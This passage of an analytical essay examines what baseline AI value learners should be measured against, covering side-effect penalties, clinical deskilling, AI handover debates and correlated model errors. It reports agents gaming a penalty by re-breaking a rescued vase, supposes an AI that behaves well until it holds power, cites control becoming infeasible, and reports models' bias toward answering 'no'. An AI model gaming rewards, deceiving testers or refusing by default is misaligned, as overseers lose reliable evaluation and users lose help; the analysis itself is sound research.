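They tried these in small simulated worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer, and the agent only has to walk to a goal. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can't return to its starting state. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent is penalised for this change even though it didn't cause it. Under two of the three measures of d, agents learned to take the sushi off the belt. A care-home program with the same baseline might try to stop a daughter from taking her mother home.

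The inaction baseline solves this problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it caused a different problem in a world where the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. Some agents therefore took the vase off, collected the reward and put it back on the belt to break.

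To see why an agent would put the vase back, suppose the penalty is 2 points for every step in which the world differs from the baseline. If 17 steps remain, an agent that leaves the vase safe earns 50 − 34 = 16 points. An agent that puts it back and lets it break after three steps earns 50 − 6 = 44 points.

With stepwise inaction, the agent is penalized for the rescue only once, when it earns the reward, so it gains nothing by undoing its work. Agents with this baseline behaved well in both worlds. On its own, the method misses delayed harm, because a vase that the agent puts on a belt is still intact one step later. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare what would happen from each state if the agent did nothing more.

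The measure of d matters too. A simple one checks only whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, so it gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability, which is the average reduction in how easily the agent can reach each possible state. Breaking a hundred vases puts many more states out of reach than breaking one, so it gets a larger penalty. Turner and colleagues later proposed attainable utility, which measures the change in the agent's ability to pursue a range of other goals.

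These penalties can apply to good changes as well as bad ones, because they are meant for cases where nobody has specified which changes are good. A tester who can score results under the admissible models of values would count the rescued vase as a gain and have no reason to want it broken.

Krakovna and colleagues also point out a weakness in stepwise inaction. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. Spilling coffee in the car is no worse than a crash, so the agent receives no penalty for it. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but a sensible default is hard to define for every task. An AI's faults can be excused in much the same way if it is compared with a worse rival that might be used instead.

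The stepwise inaction baseline also includes the effects of everything the agent has already done. For a learner in use, this is what would happen if someone switched the learner off today. That may be very different from what would have happened if nobody had ever switched it on, especially if people have come to depend on it.

### Doctors before and after AI

A study of colonoscopies suggests how much this difference can matter. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI can mark possible ones on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined the work of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 and afterwards used it on some days but not others.

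In the three months before AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In roughly the three months afterwards, the rate in colonoscopies they did without AI was 22.4%, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). With AI, the rate was 25.3%.

| Comparator | Rate without AI | Rate with AI | Apparent effect of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors before they had used AI | 28.4% | 25.3% | About 3 points worse |
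| The same doctors after they had used it | 22.4% | 25.3% | About 3 points better |

Chance could account for either of these three-point differences. But if the figures are right, AI looks helpful only because the doctors had become worse without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could partly explain AI's good results in randomised trials, where doctors who use AI for some patients also treat the patients in the comparison group. A review of 20 such trials found that AI raised detection by 8.1 points.

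Budzyń and colleagues think doctors who rely on AI may become less focused and less motivated when they work without it. The two periods weren't randomly assigned, so other explanations are possible. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and they did almost twice as many colonoscopies after they began using AI. The fall was also largest at the centres that started with the highest rates, as one would expect if those rates had been unusually high by chance. The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of such a loss of skill.

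A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Experienced doctors did so in 28.3% of colonoscopies before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3%, but once the researchers allowed for differences between the doctors, it was about the same as before AI.

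The two studies may be consistent, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. Their study also used a different AI system and measured a different outcome, and some of the less experienced doctors did few colonoscopies in the last phase.

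Whether the baseline should be doctors before or after they rely on AI depends on the decision. A hospital considering buying the system should compare its current doctors with everything that would happen after the purchase, including colonoscopies done with the AI off. In the Polish centres, the combined detection rate fell from 28.4% before AI arrived to 24.0% after. A hospital that already has the system needs to know what would happen if it gave the system up. Its doctors might find fewer adenomas at first, but they would recover if the Norwegian result applies to them. A comparison with their first unaided week would overstate the AI's value.

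The earlier baseline also becomes harder to recover. After some years, many of the doctors will have trained with AI and have no record of working without it. A region that buys a care-home program should therefore measure its officials' work beforehand, or keep some offices without the program. Otherwise the program could outperform the officials just because they were out of practice. The guarantee for the pessimistic agent in section 4 has the same gap, because the agent can meet it by matching a mentor whose skills have declined.

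### Values that change anyway

People's values also change over time, and the economist Robin Hanson argues that this makes the usual demand on AI unreasonable. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future* (Hanson, 2023), he starts by assuming that human culture is very flexible, that cultures have changed at roughly the same pace as technology and the economy, and that this pace will become more than 50 times faster in the next century or so.

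If Hanson is right, 20 years could bring as much cultural change as 1,000 years at the current rate. People alive today might then share the world with more powerful descendants who want very different things. He concludes that "even ignoring AI, our default future was never going to be aligned". Anyone who demands that AI preserve today's values is therefore judging it against the present, when the real alternative is a future in which those values fade anyway.

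Hanson (2025), in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, applies this baseline to a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. By his summary, they argue that nobody can predict what a trained mind will want once it is far more powerful, and that it will probably kill people to get it. He replies that the same reasoning would apply equally to any descendants changed by selection or training. Some people objected that AI would change faster than humans, or that human desires are less flexible. He answered that human culture also changes fast and makes people very flexible.

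Joe Carlsmith grants, for the sake of argument, the prediction that human values would drift until the future was worthless by today's standards. He concludes that anyone who cares about the future would then have a reason to steer human values too, and that a bad default doesn't make an equally bad AI acceptable. He is uneasy about controlling what later people value, though, and thinks Hanson is right to raise the problem.

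People often defend value drift by saying they are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix the values of later generations. Carlsmith thinks this proves little, because nearly anyone is glad of the process that produced their own values. Even beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would be glad that nobody prevented them from existing. He would ask instead whether the Greeks, after reflection, would be glad of how values have changed. Aristotle defended slavery, but perhaps someone could have convinced him that it was wrong. If so, its abolition was progress by his own standards. Hanson can't easily use this defence, because he thinks competition and chance have changed values more than reasoning has.

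Carlsmith also doubts that the two futures are equally bad. He thinks Hanson may exaggerate how horrified the ancient Greeks would be by the modern world. Human descendants would still have human bodies and needs, which probably limit how far their values can change. Hanson expects AI to resemble people because it will fill human jobs, and expects laws to restrain it. Carlsmith replies that fitting into the economy doesn't require human values, and that laws may not protect people once AI holds most of the power. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that an AI takeover might kill everyone, which ordinary cultural change would not.

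Hanson's argument is a good objection to any test that requires a learner to keep values exactly as they are. It doesn't show that a particular learner would do as well as the default future. Showing that would require comparing how far values would move with and without the learner, and how much of the change people would accept after thinking it over. If a learner produced in ten years changes that would otherwise have taken 500, people would have much less time to think about them.

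### Deaths on the present course

The philosopher Nick Bostrom also stresses how bad the default is, but he counts deaths instead of changes in values. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he objects to comparing the development of superintelligence to Russian roulette, because a player who puts the gun down is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day on the present course. He prefers to compare it to a dangerous operation that a patient with severe heart disease is considering.

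In his simplest model, people have 40 more years to live on average without superintelligence. If it goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. With a probability x of disaster, launching increases life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. In general, if people would live another B years under the baseline, the highest acceptable risk is 1 − B/1,400. Only the second row of the table uses Bostrom's own figure for B. The other rows show how his result would change under different baselines.

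| Baseline | Expected years left | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive today stays alive | Unlimited | None |
| No superintelligence, and death rates stay the same | 40 | 97% |
| No superintelligence, but medicine slows ageing | 200 | 86% |
| Someone else launches now, with a 60% risk of disaster | 560 | 60% |
| Someone else launches now, with a 99% risk of disaster | 14 | 99% |

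The threshold also depends on what counts as a gain. It would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives. In the model, the 1,000th year of life is worth as much as the coming year, though Bostrom notes that few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double the time they have left. His later models account for this, and the recommended delays are somewhat longer. He considers only people already alive. Anyone who also cares about future generations would accept much less risk, because extinction would prevent those generations from existing.

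Olle Häggström, in *Full Speed Ahead*, reads *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as a case for rushing ahead, which he finds abhorrent in the present circumstances. In an online discussion of the paper, a critic objected that people would quote its calculation in support of speed even though it leaves out nearly every moral and practical problem. The reply was that the calculation covers one part of a complicated question and is not a complete moral view.

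The figure of 97% also comes from comparing an immediate launch with no launch ever. If people could launch later, after more safety research, the baseline would be much better. Suppose the risk is 50% now and would be 20% in ten years. An immediate launch gives an average of 700 years of life. If one in 40 people dies each year, about 78% would survive the wait, so waiting gives an average of about 880 years, including the years people live in the meantime. An immediate launch is therefore far better than never launching but worse than waiting. If ten years of research would reduce the risk only to 45%, waiting would give about 610 years, so launching now would be better.

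Bostrom's more detailed models compare many launch dates in this way. In these models, the best plan is often to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment, since researchers could make rapid progress on safety once they had the actual system to study. The best date also depends on how many people would die while waiting. Bostrom thinks it might make sense to wait 50 years if people became confident that other medical advances would cut the rate of age-related decline by 90% within five years. About as many people would then die during the wait as during a delay of less than ten years at today's death rates.

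## Is doing as well as people too low a bar?

A value learner can improve on the world's current course and still do badly if that course is bad enough. Matching human decision-makers has the same weakness as a standard, because people decide many things badly. Some researchers would still accept less than human-level results, at least as a minimum.

### Adequate outcomes

Stuart Armstrong, whose result with Mindermann appeared in section 1, calls an outcome "adequate" if it avoids disaster and is clearly better than what a powerful AI would produce by maximising a goal picked at random. His example uses two measures of how well a person's life goes. U_p measures how far the world satisfies her preferences, and U_h measures how much pleasure she feels. An AI maximises a mixture of the two:

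U(q) = q × U_p + (1 − q) × U_h

If q is 5%, she will generally feel good, and the AI will follow her preferences when they don't make her unhappy. If q is 95%, she will get almost anything she prefers unless it makes her very miserable. These settings lead to very different worlds over the whole future, but Armstrong thinks that both would be all right and that few people would risk the survival of the universe to move q within that range. He expects trouble only near the ends. At 0, she is happy but the AI ignores her preferences. At 1, she might get everything she chooses and be miserable throughout.

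A critic asked why setting q to 5% should be safe if setting it to 0% is a disaster. Suppose that lowering q from 100% to 5% halves U_p, and that U_p turns out to be the correct measure. If extinction scores 0 and the best future scores 1, a certain score of 0.5 is as good as a coin toss between the two. Accepting the lower setting would then be as bad as accepting a 50% existential risk, meaning a risk of losing humanity's whole future.

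Armstrong replied that q has no true value. People care somewhat about both things, and they can judge a setting only by other preferences that are just as poorly defined. He admitted that his account of the danger zone was vague. In his view, losing something they care about bothers people more than gaining it pleases them, so it matters that each preference gets some weight. He also thought a "smooth minimum", which scores an outcome mostly by its lowest-scoring measure, might work better than a weighted sum.

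A simple example supports that last suggestion. Suppose an AI has 100 units of effort, and each unit adds one point to either U_p or U_h. With q at 0.6, a unit spent on preferences is worth 0.6 and a unit spent on pleasure is worth 0.4, so the AI spends all 100 on preferences even though the weight is near the middle. An AI that maximised the lower of the two measures would spend 50 on each.

Armstrong's reply rebuts the claim that U_p alone is correct, but it doesn't justify every loss. If one possible world scores 80 on preferences and 60 on pleasure, and another scores 40 and 30, the second is worse whatever q is, though it could still be adequate. Armstrong's bar is useful for separating disasters from everything else, while the unanimity rule from section 2 can also be used to choose between the outcomes that remain.

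### Human judgment in strange situations

Wei Dai, whose nuclear-weapons example appeared in section 7, doubts that human judgment is a good target outside familiar situations. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs that differ from their training data or are designed to fool them. Dai argues that human values probably fail in similar ways, and calls such failures "human safety problems". He had assumed that people go wrong only in rare cases, but came to think that they may behave sensibly in a small range of possible situations and badly in the rest.

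One of Dai's examples is a computer game that accidentally evolves creatures that seem sentient. Is it acceptable to switch the game off? Does saving it first make a difference if the player never intends to resume it? What if identical creatures live on in other copies? Dai doubts that gut feelings formed in ordinary life can answer these questions. Leaving the game running isn't a safe default, because it may use resources that could do more good elsewhere.

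The alignment researcher Rohin Shah thought the analogy with machine learning was weaker than it looks. People can reason explicitly and often know when they don't understand a situation, and this reasoning has worked well in environments very unlike those humans evolved in. Dai agreed that reasoning and gut feeling can check each other, but pointed out that both can be wrong in the same direction. He suggested cults and Nazism as possible examples of persuasion that overcame both, and expected them to fail more often against a more powerful persuader.

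Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, accepted that people behave badly in some situations and disagreed with Dai mainly about how urgent the problem is. Shah had proposed training the people who supervise an AI to judge well. Christiano noted that developers can select and train supervisors but can't replace the users the AI is supposed to help, which limits Shah's remedy. For users, he suggested studying what corrupts people's judgment, changing the default settings of products that might manipulate them, and building AI that better helps people clarify what they want.

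Dai's suggestions include having an AI answer ultimately to idealised humans, such as simulated people in a safe environment who meet new experiences only when they are ready. He considered this impractical to compute directly. It would also bring back an ideal standard, since nobody could run the comparison.

A learner that decides as well as people can still make outcomes worse by creating more of the situations that people handle badly. Suppose people decide well in 95% of familiar situations and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and a learner matches them exactly. If 2% of decisions are unfamiliar, about 94% of all decisions go well. If the learner's inventions raise the unfamiliar share to 40%, only 77% do. The learner would still pass any test that gave it and a person the same decisions. A tester would notice the decline only by comparing the results with those of a world that had changed more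 slowly.

### Who checks the learner?

People often do better than their own judgment would suggest because others check them. A company's board spends little time watching its employees, who together could ruin the company but have strong incentives not to. An official who puts someone in the wrong care home may hear about it from the family, a colleague or a court.

Suppose an official places four of every 100 applicants in the wrong home, and other people correct three of those mistakes. A program that also misplaces four, but whose decisions nobody questions, leaves four times as many people in the wrong home. The two would score the same on a test of accuracy alone. To replace the official safely, the program has to be as accurate as the official's decisions are after other people have corrected them.

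A program may be able to do better than people. A region can record all the program's decisions, let applicants appeal, and rerun hard cases as often as it likes. Rules matter as much as technology, because people who can't overrule a program, like the aged-care assessors in Australia, are no check on it.

Checks become harder to maintain as systems become more capable. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that developers who refuse to defer to such systems will find it increasingly hard to compete, and that controlling the systems will eventually become infeasible. Clymer's requirement that AI be more trustworthy than the people it replaces makes most sense in this situation, because without checks people would have to rely on the AI's good conduct. Strengthening the checks also carries a risk. When Shah imagined highly trained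 supervisors for each AI, Dai asked whether so much power might corrupt them, and Shah agreed that it could be a problem.

### Small losses over many handovers

By "deferring", Redwood Research means letting AI systems do virtually all the work of developing better successors, managing risks from elsewhere and making strategic decisions. A successor could then develop the next system, and so on. Suppose each system preserves 99% of the value that its predecessor would have achieved, and developers accept this as close enough. After 50 handovers, the share left is

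0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61

Almost two-fifths of the value has gone, although no single handover lost more than 1%.

| Loss at each handover | Left after 10 handovers | Left after 50 handovers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 95% |
| 1% | 90% | 61% |
| 5% | 60% | 8% |

The choice of comparator makes this possible. All 50 systems pass if each only has to come within 1% of the one before, but the second already fails if each has to come within 1% of the original human decision-makers. However, the original human baseline becomes harder to recover over time (see section 7).

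Developers could instead demand a smaller loss at each handover. To keep 99% of the value after 50 handovers, they could allow a loss of only about 0.02% each time. If the losses are outright failures, the 3/r rule from section 5 implies that each new system would need about 15,000 trials without a failure. With a positive margin of 1% at each handover, the value would instead grow by 64% over the 50 handovers.

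The calculation assumes that nobody repairs earlier losses. Suppose each successor makes up a fifth of the shortfall it inherits and then loses another 1% of the original value. The shortfall would level off at 5%, where the repair equals the new loss. Repair requires somebody to recognise the shortfall, though, and a system whose values have drifted may not recognise it.

Human values also drift between generations, but 50 human generations take more than 1,000 years, while AI systems might complete 50 handovers within decades.

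### Better than today and far from the best

Even steady improvement might miss most of what was possible. In "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in the series *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse use "eutopia" to mean a future that is close to ideal. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), their summary of the essay, compares reaching eutopia to sailing to an uninhabited island. A crew is more likely to arrive if the island is large and nearby, or if they navigate well and are heading for it.

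The essay examines the possibility that a society's value is the product of several factors, in which case the island may be small. In a hypothetical example, ten factors such as freedom and fair treatment each score 0.6 today on a scale from 0 to 1, and a learner raises them all to 0.8.

| How the factors combine | Today | With the learner | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1 |
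| Product | 0.006 | 0.107 | 1 |

If the factors multiply, the learner has made society almost 18 times better and still missed 89% of the possible value. One serious moral mistake could do as much damage, because a society that scores perfectly on nine factors and 0.1 on the tenth also gets only a tenth of the best possible value. If the factors are averaged instead, the same society gets 91%. So whether "better than today" is too low a bar depends on how good things combine, which is disputed.

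Moorhouse cautions that a future with only a small fraction of the value of a great one need not be bleak. Our own world with all its harm removed might achieve only a tiny part of what a great future could, but it would still be a wonderful place to live.

In *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner denies that an indescribably good world exists in the strange situations where models of human preferences stop agreeing. He thinks the idea of human preferences breaks down in those situations, so a system should avoid them. If he is right, a claim like "this system achieves a tenth of the best possible value" may be true under one admissible model and meaningless under another. A commenter on his essay replied that people can't always avoid strange situations, because new technology will make the future unlike the past.

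According to *Summary of William MacAskill’s “Better Futures”*, MacAskill favours aiming for "viatopia", a temporary state from which society can guide itself towards a near-best future, rather than for one detailed picture of the ideal. He thinks the strongest argument against his approach is that nobody knows how much people can do to make a surviving civilisation flourish. Even so, viatopia suggests that any comparative test could usefully check whether people can still change course after using the learner. A program that improves every placement but locks a region into one supplier for 30 years would look worse on that measure.

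### The price of waiting

These objections are reasons to ask for better than human performance, but that usually means waiting while people keep making the same mistakes. *The Enemy of Good*, a 2017 RAND report by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, makes this argument against waiting until driverless cars are nearly perfect.

Suppose officials in a region place 100 applicants a year in the wrong home. A program available now would misplace 90, and one available in five years would misplace 20. If the region waits for the better program instead of using the first one in the meantime, 50 more people will end up in the wrong home. The region can prefer 90 mistakes a year to 100 without believing that 90 is acceptable.

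The early program could also delay the better one, for example by removing the pressure to improve. A one-year delay would cause 70 extra misplacements, more than the 50 that the early start avoided. A delay of about eight and a half months would cancel out the benefit. But experience with the first program might speed up work on the second. The case for starting early is therefore strong only if the region would readily replace the first program with the better one.

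A region that starts early can raise the bar later. It might require the first program to match a typical official and its replacement to match the officials whom others consult about hard cases, or a panel of three. It should also keep the original comparison, so that small losses don't build up unnoticed. Christiano's suggestion of giving unusually wise people more influence fits this approach because it improves the human standard without inventing an ideal one.

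Steiner also treats human-level performance as a starting point. He considers an AI that imitates human patterns of thought but thinks faster, for longer and somewhat better. It would avoid most obviously bad things more reliably than people do, which he calls "not a ringing endorsement, but it's a start". He wants a system to avoid obvious harm, but also to stay sensitive to the full range of human values, let people express how they wish to be modelled, and be cautious about pushing the world into unfamiliar states. He worries that if developers enhance the imitator too far, its behaviour may stop reflecting the values of the human reasoning it started from.

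### The dispute of November 2026

AI companies have argued publicly about how far a comparison with people can justify handing decisions over to AI. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters of this view cite self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less or not at all once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. They argue that refusing to hand over control is irrational, or even unethical, when AI can demonstrably prevent disasters better than anyone.

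Mills also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases. Amodei had also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*).

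Amodei replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Amodei distinguished between AI governing society, which he opposes, and AI completing a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He said the second is often desirable and "will save a lot of lives", as quoted by Mills in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026).

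Not everyone accepted the reply. Axios stood by its report, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

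Whatever Amodei believes, his distinction shows why the car argument doesn't extend to government. Nearly everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, and a city can take the cars off the road if they prove dangerous. People disagree about what a good government should achieve, and many also want a say in how they are governed. If even one admissible model of their values gives enough weight to self-government, the unanimity rule will not rank an efficient AI ruler above a clumsy elected government.

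Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, adds that it is hard to see how most of humanity would consent to such a ruler, or what democracy would then mean. Teslo also questions how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. People can test whether a self-driving car is safe, because an unsafe one crashes, but an AI that behaved well until it held power would have passed every test people could give it.

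The line between tasks and government is less clear in practice. A society could automate its tax offices, courts and ministries one at a time, and each system could do better than the officials it replaced, without anyone having decided to let AI govern. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears a future in which people no longer understand finance, politics or science. Amodei himself would limit one kind of task, AI building the next generation of AI without enough human supervision, because capabilities might then advance too fast for people to control or adapt to.

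Some of the support for a handover comes from thinking the alternatives are poor. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, said in a lecture that people in the industry expect AI to take over because it seems inevitable, though they don't agree it would be good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that the AI companies know a handover is unwanted but have no better plan. The only better alternative he knows of is not to build superintelligent AI at all. If that option is really available, a handover should be judged against it too, and beating only the other plans isn't enough to pass.

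### Stakes, reversibility and power

Matching human performance is enough for some decisions and far too little for others, depending largely on how much harm a failure does before someone corrects it. Suppose a care-home program avoids ten misplacements a year, but each year has a 5% chance of developing a fault that would cause misplacements at a rate of 100 a year. If the region takes six months to find and fix a fault, the expected number of misplacements from faults is 0.05 × 100 × 0.5 = 2.5 for each year of use. That is fewer than the ten avoided, so the program is worth having. If a fix takes five years, the expected number is 25, and the region should keep its officials even though the program is just as accurate.

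Power matters because a more powerful system can do more harm, and that harm can take longer to correct. Subscribers can leave a faulty film service, but a system that runs the courts and the police might be able to stop anyone from replacing it.

| Decision | What a failure could do | Is human level enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing films | Waste some evenings | Yes |
| Placing care-home applicants, with appeals | Leave some people in the wrong home for months | Yes, if the comparison includes those who correct officials |
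| Driving cars that a city can withdraw | Kill people before the city acts | As a minimum, with a bar that rises as the cars improve |
| Designing more capable AI | Pass faults on to every later system | No, because small losses build up and may be hard to undo |
| Governing a society | Leave nobody able to take power back | No, and better results would not be enough without consent |

Once a region hands a type of decision to the program, taking it back can also become harder, because the region's officials may get out of practice. Keeping some offices without the program, which section 7 recommended for measurement, would also preserve the skills officials need to make these decisions again. The region should count those officials' salaries and extra mistakes against the program.

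## How should the standard treat errors that people do not make?

Two decision-makers can make the same number of mistakes on average and still expose people to very different dangers. A care-home program may also make mistakes that officials rarely or never make, or that they make in a different pattern. These are hard to judge by comparison with people, because the record of human decisions contains few or no examples of them.

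### Ten mistakes, or a thousand at once

Suppose officials decide 1,000 applications, and each decision has an independent 1% chance of being wrong. A program decides another 1,000, with a 1% chance of a fault that makes every decision wrong. Without the fault, it makes no mistakes.

| | Officials | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of mistakes | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of no mistakes | 0.004% | 99% |
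| Chance of more than 20 mistakes | Under 0.2% | 1% |
| Chance of 1,000 mistakes | Practically zero | 1% |

If the region can rehouse 20 people promptly, it can almost always correct all of the officials' mistakes. If the program fails, 980 people have to stay in the wrong home. The average number of people left in the wrong home is therefore close to zero with the officials and 9.8 with the program.

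Real errors usually fall between these extremes. If n decisions each go wrong with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between any two errors, the standard deviation of the number of mistakes is

√(n p(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ])

The standard deviation is about 3 for the officials, where ρ is 0, and about 100 for the program, where ρ is 1. A correlation of 0.01, which a tester could easily overlook, raises the standard deviation from 3 to 10.

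Correlation also undermines testing. The 3/r rule in section 5 assumes independent trials, but 1,000 cases run on the same program amount to a single trial of whether the fault is present. A tester who ran them would probably see no mistakes, but could not use the rule to conclude that the program fails less than 0.3% of the time.

Shared faults are easier to notice than scattered ones. A reviewer who checks 20 random files has only an 18% chance of finding any of ten scattered mistakes, but is certain to find a recognisable fault that affects every file. One repair may then correct every file. The worst case is a shared fault that reviewers can't recognise, or that does harm before anyone looks.

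Evidence about new kinds of error ranges from large measurements and controlled experiments to a single well-documented incident and arguments about systems that don't exist yet.

### When everyone uses the same program

Different regions might buy programs from different companies, hoping that the programs will make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how well this works. In one of their data sets, 71 language models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models got the same question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

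Random choice is a low baseline, because some wrong answers seem plausible to everybody. Two people who both get a question wrong would probably also choose the same wrong answer more than a third of the time. To learn whether models share more errors than officials do, a tester would have to give officials the same questions and calculate the same figure.

The correlation between models' errors still matters to anyone who uses one model to check another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated less accurate models because it marked their wrong answers as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. The panel of three officials in section 3 was right more often than any of its members because their errors were independent, but a panel of three copies of one program would be no more accurate than one copy.

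*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that sharing an algorithm can make decisions worse even if the algorithm never breaks down. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes its highest-ranked remaining candidate.

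If both firms use the algorithm, the second to hire gets whoever the algorithm ranks next. If both use recruiters, the second firm's recruiter judges the candidates independently, and that recruiter's favourite is often still available. The invented scores below show the average quality of the person a firm hires.

| | Rival uses a recruiter | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses a recruiter | 67 | 65 |
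| Firm uses the algorithm | 71 | 66 |

A firm hires better people with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it. Both then score 66 instead of the 67 they would have scored with recruiters. A tester who examined one firm at a time would approve the algorithm both times, as in the example of the two nations in section 7.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this can happen at any level of human accuracy, under two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's first choice must still be better on average than its second. And a firm that hires second must do better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking. Some more accurate algorithm will then leave both firms worse off, although a nearly perfect one would still help them both.

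The loss may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts a limit on the loss in a hiring market of this general type and concludes that monoculture (reliance on one algorithm) does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves open whether this holds in other models of the market.

A small average loss can still fall heavily on particular people. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interviewed the quarter of applicants they ranked highest for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was about 20%. Good recruiters would presumably have rejected some of those applicants too. But an applicant whom one model misjudges is less likely to find another firm that judges them correctly. Care-home applicants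 could face the same problem if neighbouring regions all bought similar programs.

### Advice that depends on the wording

People tend to judge causing harm by acting as worse than allowing equal harm by doing nothing. Psychologists call this omission bias. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found that the bias was stronger in language models than in people. In their first experiment, 285 Americans and four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, answered 13 moral dilemmas and nine questions about cooperation (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*).

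Some questions were about whether to help others at a cost to oneself, for example by staying in a job that one hates but that helps many people. People chose to help about half the time, whether or not it meant changing course. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that the models also chose to help about half the time when helping required a change, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

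Most of the models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. On everyday dilemmas adapted from an online forum, the gap between "yes" and "no" averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points for the four models. A model with an extreme form of this bias would tell a widow not to move if she asked whether to move, and not to stay if she asked whether to stay.

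A test that compares only averages could miss such an error. If half the applicants ask whether to move and half ask whether to stay, a program that always answers "no" will advise exactly half of them to move. An official who reads every file carefully might also advise half of them to move. The tester can tell the two apart by asking about each case in both forms and counting the contradictions.

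Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested eight models on two versions of each of 218 dilemmas. In one dilemma, a friend can put a badly injured deer out of its misery. One version asks whether to tell the friend to go ahead, and the other asks whether to stop a friend who is about to do so. A model that answers "no" to both favours inaction regardless of what happens to the deer. The models favoured inaction in this way in between 6% and 55% of the dilemmas. Within each of three model families, the larger model did so less often. In the Llama family, the rate fell from 49% to 11%.

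Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate of bias towards inaction but the highest rate of the opposite bias. It recommended intervening in both versions of 23% of the dilemmas. Asking models to state a moral principle before answering reduced the bias towards inaction, but also moved some answers towards the opposite bias. A developer who reported only the rate of bias towards inaction could therefore present a shift to the opposite bias as an improvement.

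These figures probably overstate how often the problem arises in ordinary use. Lee and colleagues chose dilemmas on which simulated philosophers disagreed. The average rate was 30% on those dilemmas and 17% on a random sample of the larger set from which they were chosen. The study also had no human participants, so its results can't show whether a model that contradicts itself in 6% of dilemmas does worse than people. Cheung and colleagues made that comparison, but with models that are now old.

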